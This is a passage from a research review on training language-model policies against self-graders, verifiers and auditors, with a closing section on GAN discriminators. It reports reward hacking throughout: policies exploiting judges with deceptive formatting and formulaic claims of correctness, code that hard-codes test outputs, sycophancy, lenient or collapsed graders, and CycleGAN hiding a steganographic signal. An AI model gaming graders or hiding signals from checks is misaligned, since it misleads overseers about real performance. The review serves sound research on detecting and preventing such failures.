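The judge–truth gap can also grow without training the policy or the judge, if the judge selects from more answers. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and the judge chose among them. As the number of programs to choose from rose from one to 16, the gap grew from 20 to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

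#### Changing the judge

Training the Qwen policy against a Llama judge still left a gap of about 40 points. Using the unanimous verdict of a panel of judges from the three model families as the reward also failed. The share of the policy's wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge that had no part in the reward also rose, from 56% to 85%.

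Making the judge commit to its own answer first, as Zhou's second bound requires, cut the false-positive rate on 128 test problems to 1.2%, from 71.9% for a judge that was only told to solve the problem itself. A Llama judge under the same rule accepted 3.5% of wrong answers. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. When its verdict was used as the reward, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate on the same problems climbed from 65% to 89%.

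These results depend on how well the judge can solve the problems alone. If it solves 93% of them, comparing answers with its own is close to checking them against the answer key. On the coding problems, where the judges were less reliable, writing a solution first narrowed the gap from 38 points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but widened it from 59 to 64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

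The study also covers a narrow range of conditions. No policy had more than 14 billion parameters, most runs lasted two rounds, and only one run tested self-play with step-by-step reasoning. An accuracy of 20% leaves far more room for inflated scores than a developer would normally see on problems this easy. The results show that a policy can learn answers that several unrelated judges wrongly accept, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

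### When the policy can improve

A model that can write out its reasoning can also earn reward by getting more answers right. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained the base version of Qwen3-4B on the same problem set with full written solutions. The reward was the log-probability that the model, with its current weights, assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, closely matching the accuracy of a second model trained on the true answers.

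They then kept training far past that point. Accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or asserting that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts interpret this as the model exploiting the judge's tendency to agree. A developer who had stopped at 90% would have concluded, correctly up to that point, that self-grading matched an answer key.

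This collapse makes Zhou's first bound less reassuring for accurate policies, because training itself lowered accuracy and so loosened the bound on the judge–truth gap. Updating the judge was probably not the main cause. Early in training, a judge with current weights and one frozen at the start gave similar results, and accuracy also peaked and then declined under frozen judges from two other model families. Averaging the verdicts of four models smoothed the reward but did not prevent the collapse.

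Rentschler and Roberts found that showing the judge even a few correct answers helped. With answers to 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable in the extended run, and with 1% it declined only slightly. Those answers had become part of the reward, so they could no longer serve as a hidden key. Testing whether such a repair has worked requires separate problems whose answers were not used in the reward.

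Some self-grading rewards have tracked true accuracy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) adds a trained output layer to a language model so that it answers a multiple-choice question with a probability for each option. The paper reports that training on this reward worked as well as training on the answer key, and that the gap between reward and true accuracy stayed stable throughout. The exception was a set of 1,758 problems that the base model mostly failed. On these, the judge assigned an average probability of correctness of 0.28, while true accuracy was 0.17, and training on the answer key worked better. Overconfidence on the hardest problems is a concern for joint training because the policy and grader are most likely to both lack the right answer there.

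The same paper includes a run with random rewards as a control, which other studies could also use. Earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve under reinforcement learning even when the rewards are random. A rise in accuracy on the hidden key therefore does not prove that the grader caused it, unless the random-reward run shows a smaller rise.

### Weak and strong judges

The strength of the judge also matters. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A copy of the original model, kept fixed throughout training, judged the solutions, and a program that checked the arithmetic served as the hidden key. The judge saw only the part of the output marked as the answer, so the policy could not influence it through commentary elsewhere.

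The experiment compared four wordings of the judge's instructions. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under every wording. Later, under the three less explicit wordings, the policy learned to get wrong answers accepted by using misleading calculations and deceptive formatting, and the judge's reward diverged from the true reward. Under the most detailed wording, the judge's reward kept tracking the true reward, and the policy improved by about 20%, as it did when the checking program supplied the reward. All four judges had the same weights and looked equally reliable at the start, so an accuracy test before training would not have distinguished the most detailed wording from the other three.

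Simonds and colleagues report that GPT-4o, a much larger model, was less sensitive to wording and resisted exploitation better. They used it to judge a reasoning model that practised integration problems, and tested that model on a qualifying exam for a university integration contest. The model's score rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o itself scored only 42%. A judge can therefore be useful without being better at the task than the policy, at least where checking a solution is easier than finding one. The evidence is thin, since the exam has 20 problems and the researchers stopped because of cost while the score was still rising. The run may also have been too short to show a collapse like the one Rentschler and Roberts saw, which came only after a long period of success.

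On a set of simpler integrals, the policy kept improving even though the 7-billion-parameter judge wrongly accepted about 10% of incorrect solutions and this rate crept upwards. Some of those apparent errors came from the checking program, which could not read badly formatted solutions and marked them wrong even when the mathematics was right. A hidden key can therefore exaggerate the judge's false-positive rate, and an apparent gain in accuracy may partly reflect better formatting. For this reason, the researchers marked the final exam by hand. Zhou's whole-number answers largely avoid this formatting problem.

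### When the grader changes

In the experiments so far, the clearest failures came from changes in the answers. The main case in which the grader appears to have changed comes from Dash and colleagues at the AI company Cohere. They trained one model, Command R7B, to follow instructions and to grade its own responses with the same weights. Another model wrote a checklist of requirements for each prompt in advance, and the reward depended on how many items the grader marked as met. The hidden key was IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as a word limit or a banned keyword.

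Without safeguards, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues report that the measured reward rose during this time, and they attribute the fall to always-yes collapse, in which the grader approves almost every item. A related run supports this explanation. With the starting model as a fixed grader, the trained policy scored 73.83% after 200 steps, so it neither improved nor collapsed. This comparison is only suggestive because the two runs differed in length.

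The grader probably still scored responses differently for part of the run and favoured some of the wrong ones, which would mean the answers drifted as well. A grader that approved everything would not explain the whole fall, because equal rewards give the policy nothing to learn from.

Dash and colleagues combined several safeguards, each aimed at a different weakness:

- **Repeated votes.** The grader judges each checklist item several times, which makes the reward less noisy.
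- **Labelled examples.** The model also trains as a grader on a fixed set of responses with known verdicts. These give it a standard of correctness that does not depend on what the policy tends to write.
- **Replayed responses.** Recent outputs of the policy join the grader's training data when its own votes on them are clear enough, as negative examples as well as positive ones. This trains the grader on current mistakes.
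- **A penalty on approval.** The penalty on "yes" votes in failed responses, which the previous section described, acts directly against a general loosening.

All the runs with safeguards began from the starting model and lasted 100 steps.

| Training set-up | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, before training | 73.89% |
| Labelled examples, three votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77% |
| Labelled examples, three votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56% |
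| Labelled and replayed examples, three votes | 76.27% |
| Labelled and replayed examples, eight votes | 77.02% |

The heavier penalty gave a lower score, possibly because it also suppressed approvals that the policy needed in order to learn. The full combination scored about three points higher than the starting model. With 541 prompts, a score near 75% has a standard error of almost two points if each prompt counts once, so the differences between neighbouring rows are too small to rank the safeguards with confidence. The runs stopped at a quarter of the length of the run that failed, so they also don't show whether the safeguards prevent a late collapse.

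A stronger external grader helped much more. With the same checklists, the policy reached 82.41% after 200 steps using a fixed 20-billion-parameter grader and 84.00% using a 120-billion-parameter one. The safeguards made self-grading usable in short runs, but they needed labels from outside the loop and recovered only part of the gain from a stronger grader.

### Two failures, different symptoms

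Zhou's main experiment and the unprotected Cohere run by Dash and colleagues would look alike on a chart of the reward, but their accuracy on the hidden key differed. In Zhou's runs, accuracy stayed flat, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have thought the policy had stopped learning, which is common and rarely alarming. The failure was visible only when accuracy was compared with the pass rate, whereas in the Cohere run the accuracy curve alone was enough to show it.

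The remedies differ for the same reason. If a grader has become too lenient, a stronger penalty or more labelled examples may make it stricter. Zhou's wrong answers also passed judges with fixed weights, so the useful change in that case was to require the grader to produce its own answer. Checking answers against the hidden key revealed both failures because the result does not depend on how an answer reads or on which of the two models changed. A developer still needs to score the same answers with a fixed-weight grader to tell the two causes apart.

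### Where no key exists

A hidden key can reveal collusion only on the properties it checks. Dash and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for two science-fiction books with their authors and a fixed closing phrase. A program can count the items and look for the phrase, but it cannot check whether the books are science fiction. The policy could list unsuitable books and the grader could accept them, while the score on this key remained perfect. In mathematics, a match on the final answer likewise does not establish that the reasoning was sound.

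Most safety questions resemble the choice of books more than the closing phrase, because there is no single right output to match. Yuan and colleagues suggested that self-rewarding models might learn to catch harder safety problems in later rounds, but did not test this. A test would need correct verdicts on questions such as whether advice could help someone cause harm, or whether an agent's report of its own work is honest. These verdicts can depend on who is asking and what happens afterwards, and experts may disagree about them. Failures may also be so rare that a key of a thousand cases contains few or none.

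Developers can build a partial key by planting flaws, for example by inserting a security flaw into a program and recording whether the grader finds it. This key measures the grader's false-positive rate only on the planted flaws. The policy's own flaws may be of a different kind, especially after training has favoured the ones the grader misses.

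## Experiments in which the grader is trained too: when it helps and when the pair degenerates

In Dash and colleagues' unprotected run, the grader got worse as it trained alongside the policy. In other experiments, the policy exploited a grader with fixed weights, and updating the grader prevented the damage. Much of the difference is due to where the grader's labels come from and what the grader is rewarded for.

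### Labels from a rule

Hong and colleagues ran the clearest comparison of fixed and updated reward models. Their Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, started with 74.1% accuracy on GSM8K and 20.2% on a set of olympiad problems. Training against the fixed reward model cut these scores to 30.8% and 1.4%, while training against the updated one raised them to 77.0% and 23.2%.

Both reward models received the correct answer along with the policy's solution, an advantage that graders in self-rewarding training lack. They only had to decide whether the two matched, but the policy still found wrong solutions that the fixed reward model accepted.

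In the updated version, called Cooper, the policy writes 16 solutions to each problem. Math-Verify, a rule-based program, compares their final answers with the correct one, and the system picks a solution that passes. A second language model rewrites this solution to end in a wrong answer, and Math-Verify checks that the new answer fails. The system then trains the reward model to score the original above the rewrite. If the system cannot build a valid pair, it skips the problem.

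Math-Verify rarely accepts a wrong answer but often rejects a right one in an unusual format. On a benchmark of solutions with known verdicts, 345 of the 360 it accepted were right (96%), but it accepted only 345 of the 549 right ones (63%). Cooper takes its positive examples only from what Math-Verify accepts, so rejecting a right answer removes a training example without creating a wrong label. The check on the rewrites is weaker, since 204 of the 738 solutions that Math-Verify rejected were right. Cooper never uses the reward model's own verdicts to make labels, so those verdicts cannot train the model to be more lenient.

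The jointly trained reward model's accuracy on the same benchmark stayed within half a point of 89.7% throughout training. The fixed reward model had scored 89.4%, but the policy still exploited it. An anchor set would therefore not have distinguished the collapsed run from the stable one.

Cooper, which updates the reward model during training, also did only slightly better than training without a reward model. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks was 58.0%, compared with 57.5% when Math-Verify alone supplied the reward. In this case, Math-Verify, the outside signal that kept the grader accurate, could have replaced the grader with little loss of accuracy.

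There is also evidence that graders benefit from practice on the policy's current outputs. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write programs and to judge them in pairs, using labels from test cases that came from outside the model. The model did better on every benchmark when it practiced on the programs it was currently writing than when it practiced on programs collected before training. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader of reasoning steps that was not updated and became less accurate as the policy trained.

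### Labels from a vote

Developers without an answer key often use a majority vote as the grader. The model answers each problem many times, and the answers that match the most common one earn the reward, so the grader changes whenever the policy does.

In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tracked two quantities during such training, checking them against true answers that the training did not use. Label accuracy is the share of problems on which the most common answer is right, and reward accuracy is the share of individual answers that are rewarded correctly. For a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, label accuracy stayed near 70%, while reward accuracy fell from about 95% to 80%.

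Reward accuracy can be high even when the label is wrong. Suppose the most common answer to a problem is wrong, but only 16 of 64 attempts give it, and the other 48 give various other wrong answers. Those 48 correctly earn nothing, so 75% of the rewards are right. Training then makes the most common answer more common still, and once 60 attempts give it, only 4 of the 64 rewards are right. If the attempts agreed completely on every problem, reward accuracy would equal label accuracy, which was about 70% here.

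Pan and colleagues call this the "consensus trap". The average reward is the share of attempts that agree with the majority, so it rises as the model's answers become more uniform, whether or not the majority is right. Discarding problems where the winning answer had few votes did not improve reward accuracy, because the harmful errors had many votes.

As a remedy, CoVerRL has the same model also act as a verifier. It judges up to eight of the solutions that reached the most common answer, and the problem stays in training only if more than half of those judged pass. The verifier is trained to label the most common answer "correct" and the rarest one "incorrect".

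With this verifier, reward accuracy stayed above 90% and label accuracy rose from 75% to 88%. Some of the rise in label accuracy probably reflects which problems passed the filter. But the policy also improved, reaching 69.0% on 500 competition problems, compared with 65.1% under majority voting alone. When Pan and colleagues kept the verifier but stopped training it, the policy reached only 64.6%, so the gain depended on updating the verifier.

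This result is surprising because no label came from outside the loop. It works because the most common answer is right far more often than the rarest one, which gives the verifier a noisy but useful training signal. However, when a wrong majority answer passes the filter, the verifier learns to accept it. After training, the verifier still accepted just over 50% of wrong solutions, down from about 78%. Among wrong answers with more than a fifth of the votes, it accepted about 60% after 100 steps. On problems so hard that most majority answers are wrong, the same procedure would presumably make the verifier worse.

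#### Why the examples must balance

CoVerRL collects equal numbers of verdicts on the most common and the rarest answer, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict is right exactly half the time. With unequal numbers, such a verifier could be right more often.

Pan and colleagues also combined majority voting with an existing method that lacks this balance. The verifier came to reject nearly every solution, right or wrong. Accuracy after the model revised its rejected answers fell from about 45% to almost zero, and then accuracy on first attempts collapsed too. They suggest that the verifier learned mostly from wrong solutions, because these vary widely while solutions with the majority answer resemble one another. The comparison also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the imbalance may not be the only cause. Dash and colleagues describe the opposite failure, in which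 the grader accepts everything, so a degenerating grader can become either too strict or too lenient.

The verifier also needed room to reason. When it had none, its verdicts shrank within 100 steps from more than 500 tokens (word fragments) to bare statements such as "The answer is correct", and they were less accurate.

### Rewards for easy tests and easy judgements

A computer can grade programs by running tests, but someone has to write the tests. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, argue that a single model should not write tests for its own program if it can read the program and earns reward in both roles, because the reward for passing an easy test can outweigh the penalty for writing it. They did not test this incentive argument experimentally, since their single-model comparison hid the program from the test writer.

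Code-A1 uses two models with opposed rewards. One writes programs and earns more when they pass, and the other reads each program and earns more when its tests make the program fail. Opposition alone would reward impossible tests, so the system runs every test on a reference solution. It discards tests that do not run and corrects those that predict the wrong output. The test writer's reward is

α × (share of valid tests) + (1 − α) × (difficulty of the tests)

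When only the tests' validity counted (α = 1), the tests became trivial and the program writer's reward was inflated. When validity had no weight (α = 0), training was unstable. An even split worked best. With it, the smallest program writer averaged 57.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 56.2% when human-written tests supplied the reward. The lead shrank to 0.4 points for the program writer with seven billion parameters.

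Letting the test writer read the program helped more. Hiding the program lowered the smallest model's score on one benchmark from 72.7% to 68.7%. A trained grader can also catch errors that fixed tests miss. In one example, a program that searched for three numbers with a given sum passed all the human-written tests, although it mishandled repeated numbers. After training, the test writer exposed the bug by producing lists full of repeats.

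The system also stores tests that earlier programs failed and uses them to measure the difficulty of new tests. If current programs pass the new tests more often than the stored ones, the new tests are easier. This comparison warns the developer of grader drift, although the stored tests depend on the same reference solutions.

#### Empty programs

In V1, the verifier scores two programs at once, and real test cases determine the rewards for both the programs and the verifier. Singh and colleagues describe two ways the generator and verifier can still degenerate. In the first, the verifier gives every program a score of 0.5. The true value is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, so if the verifier's reward were one minus its distance from the true value, a score of 0.5 would always earn half the maximum. V1 therefore gives the verifier no reward unless its score is within 0.2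 of the true value.

In the second failure, called the "Empty Solution Loop", the generator drifts towards empty or obviously wrong programs because they are easy to judge. The verifier earns its full reward when it scores two empty programs 0. Because this reward is for the verdicts, not the programs, it presumably affects the generator through the weights the two share. V1 breaks the loop by training the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct program. The main text describes both failures but does not measure how far they went.

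The verifier is right about every empty program, so these programs involve no shared blind spot. The judge–truth gap would be close to zero while the policy became useless, and a developer who watched only the verifier's accuracy would see an improvement.

#### Tests that accept everything

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a less obvious mistake in rewarding tests. In its system, CURE, one model writes both programs and tests. CURE uses trusted tests to determine which programs are correct, then rewards the model's own tests based on which of those programs pass them. A natural reward scheme, 1 for a test that every correct program passes and 0 otherwise, also gives 1 to a test that accepts every program.

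CURE's reward also counts the incorrect programs. If every correct program passes a test, the test gets one point for each incorrect program that fails it. If any correct program fails the test, the test loses one point for each incorrect program that passes. Suppose 6 of 16 programs are correct. One test accepts all 16, and another accepts the 6 correct programs and rejects 7 of the 10 incorrect ones. Both tests score 1 under the simple reward, but under CURE's the first scores 0 and the second scores 7.

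This rule comes from an analysis of how well a set of tests can pick out a right program. Let *p* be the share of tests that are correct, *a* the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and *b* the chance that it passes an incorrect one. Choosing the program that passes the most tests becomes reliable as tests are added only if

μ = *p*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *p*)*b*

is positive. After 100 training steps, the simple reward left *a* at 42.2% and *b* at 14.7%, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under CURE's reward. If half the tests were correct in both cases, μ would be 0.22 and 0.27. The bound in the paper depends on μ² times the number of tests, so the simple reward would require about 60% more tests for the same guarantee. The simple reward made the tests looser but did not cause a collapse, and this kind of damage is easy to overlook.

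### Training an auditor against an exploiter

Opposed rewards can also help find the weaknesses of an existing grader, an idea related to training provers against verifiers. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models using a reward model with fixed weights. The "Hacker" is a language model that earns reward for high scores and for escaping detection. The "Auditor" is a small network that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a response is genuine.

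The Auditor's positive examples are responses that people preferred, which Beigi and colleagues also checked against measures specific to each task. Its negative examples come from the Hacker, but a high score does not prove that a response is an exploit. The system therefore computes

S = (1 − C) × G

Here G measures how far the Hacker's response outscores the one people preferred. C compares two directions in the reward model's activations: from the rejected response to the preferred one, and from the rejected response to the Hacker's. S is large when the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one but the two directions differ.

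After this contest, the Auditor's weights stay fixed and a new policy trains on the reward model's score multiplied by A^γ, where A is the Auditor's estimate and γ sets the severity. In a test on high-scoring responses, the reward model gave genuine ones 0.91 on average and exploits 0.89, so its score could not separate them. The Auditor averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, the genuine responses would keep about 79% of their reward and the exploits about 4%.

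Beigi and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy (abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees), padding, and code written to cheat the tests, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The third column shows the results when they retrained the reward model on the Hacker's responses without an Auditor.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model | With the Auditor |
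|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Programs that cheat | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |

The Auditor helped in all three cases, but the policy still cheated on tests almost five times as often as before training. An Auditor is better at detecting new exploits when they resemble the ones it was trained on. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1, an Auditor trained on sycophancy scored 0.77 at detecting padding, and one trained on padding scored 0.75 at detecting sycophancy. The same two scored only 0.58 and 0.55 at detecting cheating programs. The Auditor could therefore miss an exploit unlike any that the Hacker tried.

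Beigi and colleagues warn that the method may not suit reward models trained jointly with the policy. Updating the reward model would change the activations that the Auditor takes as input, so the Auditor would have to be retrained.

### How much outside signal is enough

Few experiments directly vary the amount of outside signal. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* reports one that does, using a verifier that had planted faults and did not learn. At regular intervals, a fully accurate verifier replaced it for one training step.

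The share of accurate steps needed depended on the fault. In runs where accuracy would have levelled off too low, one accurate step in 10 was mostly enough for the policy to recover, though it learned more slowly than with clean rewards. In runs that would have collapsed, one accurate step in 10 only slowed the collapse slightly, and it took one in 2 to prevent it.

The outcome depends partly on whether the exploit interferes with correct work. When the faulty verifier rewarded the word "Certainly", the policy put it at the front of mostly sound arithmetic. When the verifier rewarded "python", the policy wrote code and made up its output instead of doing the calculation. The initial false-positive rate was a poor predictor of the damage. A verifier that accepted near misses only on one side of the right answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, although it wrongly accepted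 fewer answers at the start.

In most of the alternating runs, the faulty verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 100%. The policy learned to combine the exploit with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything and gave the policy nothing to learn from, so all the useful learning happened in the accurate steps. Good accuracy in such a run does not mean the blind spot has closed, and the policy could start to exploit it again if the accurate steps stopped. If the grader were also learning, the false acceptances might enter its training labels, but this experiment did not test that.

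The outside signal does not have to be perfect if its errors are random. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards on 40% of the questions were reversed, and 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so tolerance varies between models. The 10% of answers that kept Rentschler and Roberts' self-grading run stable comes from one model on easy problems, and none of these numbers is a safe general threshold.

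The outside check also has to run for long enough. Reward and true accuracy diverged near step 120 in Hong and colleagues' run with a fixed reward model, and near steps 250 and 450 in two studies that Gupta and Joshi review. The successful joint runs were often shorter than that, so their good results do not rule out a later failure. Code-A1 trained for 111 steps and V1 for 150, while CURE's larger models trained for 350.

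### What a developer could notice without the answers

The reward designs that favour collusion let a grader earn full reward without rejecting any plausible wrong answers. A vote rewards agreement, a validity score rewards tests that run, and CURE's simple reward is for accepting correct programs. Most of the successful designs require the grader to distinguish a better output from a worse one on the same problem. Cooper and CURE need a trusted check to determine which output is better, while CoVerRL relies on the vote. The labelled examples in Dash and colleagues' system serve a similar purpose.

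All of these studies used ground truth to determine what had gone wrong. A developer without it would have had only the signs in the last column of this table.

| Training set-up | What goes wrong | Sign without ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | The policy exploits it | The reward suddenly jumps to nearly 1.0 |
| Majority vote | The policy repeats its errors | Answers become more alike |
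| Verifier trained without balanced examples | It rejects everything | "Correct" verdicts almost disappear |
| Verifier trained on pairs of wrong programs | The generator writes empty programs | Programs become very short |
| Tests rewarded only for validity | Tests become trivial | New tests are easier than stored ones |
| Tests rewarded for accepting right programs | Wrong programs pass more often | None that is distinctive |

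A developer who read a few outputs could catch the empty programs and the verifier that rejects everything. Majority voting is harder to judge because answers also become more alike when a model learns to solve the problems. With CURE's simple reward, better programs and looser tests would both raise the pass rate.

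## Image generators and the networks that judge them

A grader trained to oppose the policy is rewarded for finding bad outputs, but it can still miss some. Image generation has the longest record of what such graders miss, beginning with *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which compared its method to a contest between counterfeiters and the police.

### Two networks with opposed losses

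In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the policy is a *generator*, G, which turns a list of random numbers *z* into an image. The grader is a discriminator, D, which takes an image *x* and returns the probability that it is real. Training alternates between the two. The discriminator first learns from a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones. Its weights then stay fixed while the generator learns to produce images that score higher. Both steps concern the same quantity:

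V = E[ log D(*x*) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(*z*))) ]

The discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's updates lower it. (In practice, the generator usually maximises log D(G(*z*)) instead, which gives it a stronger learning signal early on.)

For a given generator, the best possible discriminator returns an image's probability among real images divided by the sum of its probabilities among real and generated images. An image three times as common among real images as among generated ones would score 0.75. With this discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the real and generated distributions are. V is lowest only when the generator reproduces the real distribution, and the discriminator then returns ½ for every image.

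A real discriminator has limited size and incomplete training, so V gives only a lower bound on that distance. A discriminator that has learned nothing and returns ½ for every image also produces V = −log 4, or about −1.39, even if the generated images are pure noise. The generator's loss can also get worse while its images improve, if the discriminator improves faster. The losses therefore measure how the two networks perform against each other, not image quality.

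Goodfellow and colleagues also warned against training the generator for too long without updating the discriminator. The generator can then turn many random inputs into the same image, a failure now known as mode collapse.

### Adversarial training today

Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, have since replaced GANs as the dominant method. Adversarial training is now used mainly as a later stage that makes these models faster. *One-Forcing* (2026) lists several systems that use it to reduce image or video generation to one or a few steps.

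Adversarial training is still unstable. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) reports that applying it directly to a diffusion model led to collapse. The remedy was to train a one-step generator with blurry output by another method before adding the discriminator.

The discriminator's input also matters. *AAD-1* (2026) compares a video discriminator that judged each frame without access to later frames with one that judged the whole clip at once. The first tended to let the generator collapse into static video, while the second was more stable. Judging frames separately probably gave too little protection against missing motion because every frame of a frozen video can look real.

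### A hidden signal between two translators

The clearest case of two image networks learning to cooperate comes from CycleGAN, a system that learns to translate between two kinds of images without matched examples. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it for 500 epochs (passes through the data) on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. Network F turned photographs into maps, and network G turned maps into photographs. Two discriminators checked whether the results looked like real maps and real photographs. Another loss penalised any difference between an original image and its reconstruction after passing through both networks.

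The reconstructions were nearly identical to the original photographs, which should be impossible because a map leaves out most of what a photograph contains, such as the colour of a roof. In one case, black dots on a white roof reappeared perfectly, although the map showed the roof as solid grey. When Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast in apparently empty parts of the map, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern. F had stored the missing detail in this pattern, and G had learned to use it to reconstruct the photograph.

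One experiment on the signal added random noise to the maps and measured how much the reconstructed photographs changed, averaged over 50 photographs. Invisible noise, with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, changed the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction.

They also showed that the signal carried specific content. They edited a tree into a photograph at one location, then at another, and recorded how each edit changed the map. Adding both changes to the original map made G draw both trees.

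G contributed by becoming more sensitive to faint signals during training. Chu and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an ordinary map that would make G produce a photograph of their choosing, and this change became smaller as training went on. Both networks were trained to reduce the same reconstruction loss, and a hidden signal reduced it, so neither network needed any intent for this to happen. The discriminators did not prevent it because the maps still looked real.

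#### Perturbing what passes between the networks

The noise experiment suggests a general test for jointly trained policies and graders. A developer can change the policy's outputs in ways that should not affect their quality, then have the grader score them again. The change could be a paraphrase or a different layout for written answers, or new variable names for programs. A large fall in the score suggests that the grader was responding to something other than the content.

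Some graders are sensitive to wording in general, so the test needs a control. The developer should make the same changes to good answers from another source. If only the policy's answers lose their high scores, the policy has probably learned to produce a feature that the grader rewards. The developer could repeat the test at each checkpoint to see whether this sensitivity is growing, as it did in G.

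Smooth noise, which varied gradually across the map, hardly affected the reconstruction, so a test that used only smooth noise would have missed the signal. Disturbance tests also miss blind spots that depend on meaning. If a grader accepts a plausible but wrong number, it will probably still accept that number when the text is paraphrased.

### How little variety can satisfy a discriminator

A generator can also satisfy its discriminator with realistic images that lack variety. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that a discriminator of limited size cannot rule this out. Suppose a generator can produce only *m* different images, drawn at random from the real distribution. If *m* is large enough, no discriminator with *p* parameters can distinguish its output from the full distribution by more than a small margin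 ε. Apart from constants and logarithms, the required number is

*m* ≈ *p* / ε²

The argument is similar to the one behind opinion polls. For any one discriminator with scores between 0 and 1, the chance that its average score on *m* random images differs from its average on the full distribution by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²*m*). With N possible discriminators, the chance that at least one differs by that much is at most N times this bound. The number of meaningfully different discriminators grows roughly exponentially with *p*, so an *m* proportional to *p*/ε² makes the combined chance tiny.

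More training data does not help, because the limit comes from the size of the discriminator. To detect that a generator produces only a small set of images, the discriminator would in effect have to recognise those particular images, and it can store only a limited number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes more broadly that such theorems describe the chosen game and do not guarantee that the game captures every aspect of the data.

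The formula gives a number of images that is always enough but may be far more than a generator needs. For a discriminator with a million parameters and a margin of 0.1, that number is about 100 million. Experiments were therefore needed to test whether real GANs had much less variety than real data.

#### The birthday test

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, answered it with a test based on the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of only 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. The test has three steps:

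1. Generate a batch of *s* images.
2. Have a program pick out the most similar pairs, for example the top 20.
3. Have a person check whether any of those pairs are duplicates, and repeat with new batches.

A batch of *s* images contains about *s*²/2 pairs. If the generator produces N different images with equal probability, each pair matches with probability 1/N, so

chance of at least one duplicate ≈ 1 − exp(−*s*² / 2N)

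Setting this chance to one half gives N ≈ 0.72*s*². Arora and Zhang use the simpler estimate *s*².

They tested generators trained on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For a standard GAN, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. They estimated that the generator could produce at most about 160,000 different faces, while the formula above gives about 115,000. With batches of 640, the chance of a duplicate rose to 90%, which implies about 89,000. A different type of GAN needed batches of 1,000, which suggests up to a million faces, five times the size of the training set but still far below the variety of human faces.

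For small images of objects, the generator produced much more variety in some categories than in others. Finding duplicates took batches of 500 images for aeroplanes and ships, but only 50 for cars and frogs. By the simple estimate, the generator could produce only about 2,500 different cars, fewer than the 6,000 images of each category in the dataset.

The closest training images to the duplicates that Arora and Zhang could find looked clearly different, so a check for memorisation would have missed the problem. In a rough experiment with discriminators of several sizes, variety grew almost in proportion to discriminator size before levelling off. This fits the theory, although they varied only the width of the network.

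A batch can contain duplicates even when overall variety is high. If a generator produced one image 10% of the time and was otherwise extremely varied, a batch of 20 would often contain a duplicate, but the fault would be overproducing that image rather than low variety. The test also requires sharp images, because people cannot tell whether two blurry faces are the same.

In language-model training, the birthday test suits open-ended tasks such as writing stories, where a developer could look for repeated plots. It is of little use for mathematics problems with a single right answer, because a competent policy should repeat the same answer.

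### When a frozen measure shares the grader's features

Since the losses could not measure quality, researchers came to rely on an outside measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It works much like a frozen judge, a second grader with fixed weights that plays no part in the reward. An image classifier called Inception-v3 converts each image into 2,048 numbers, its *features*. FID then compares the average μ and covariance Σ of these features for real (r) and generated (g) images:

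FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ )

Tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means that the two sets of features are more alike.

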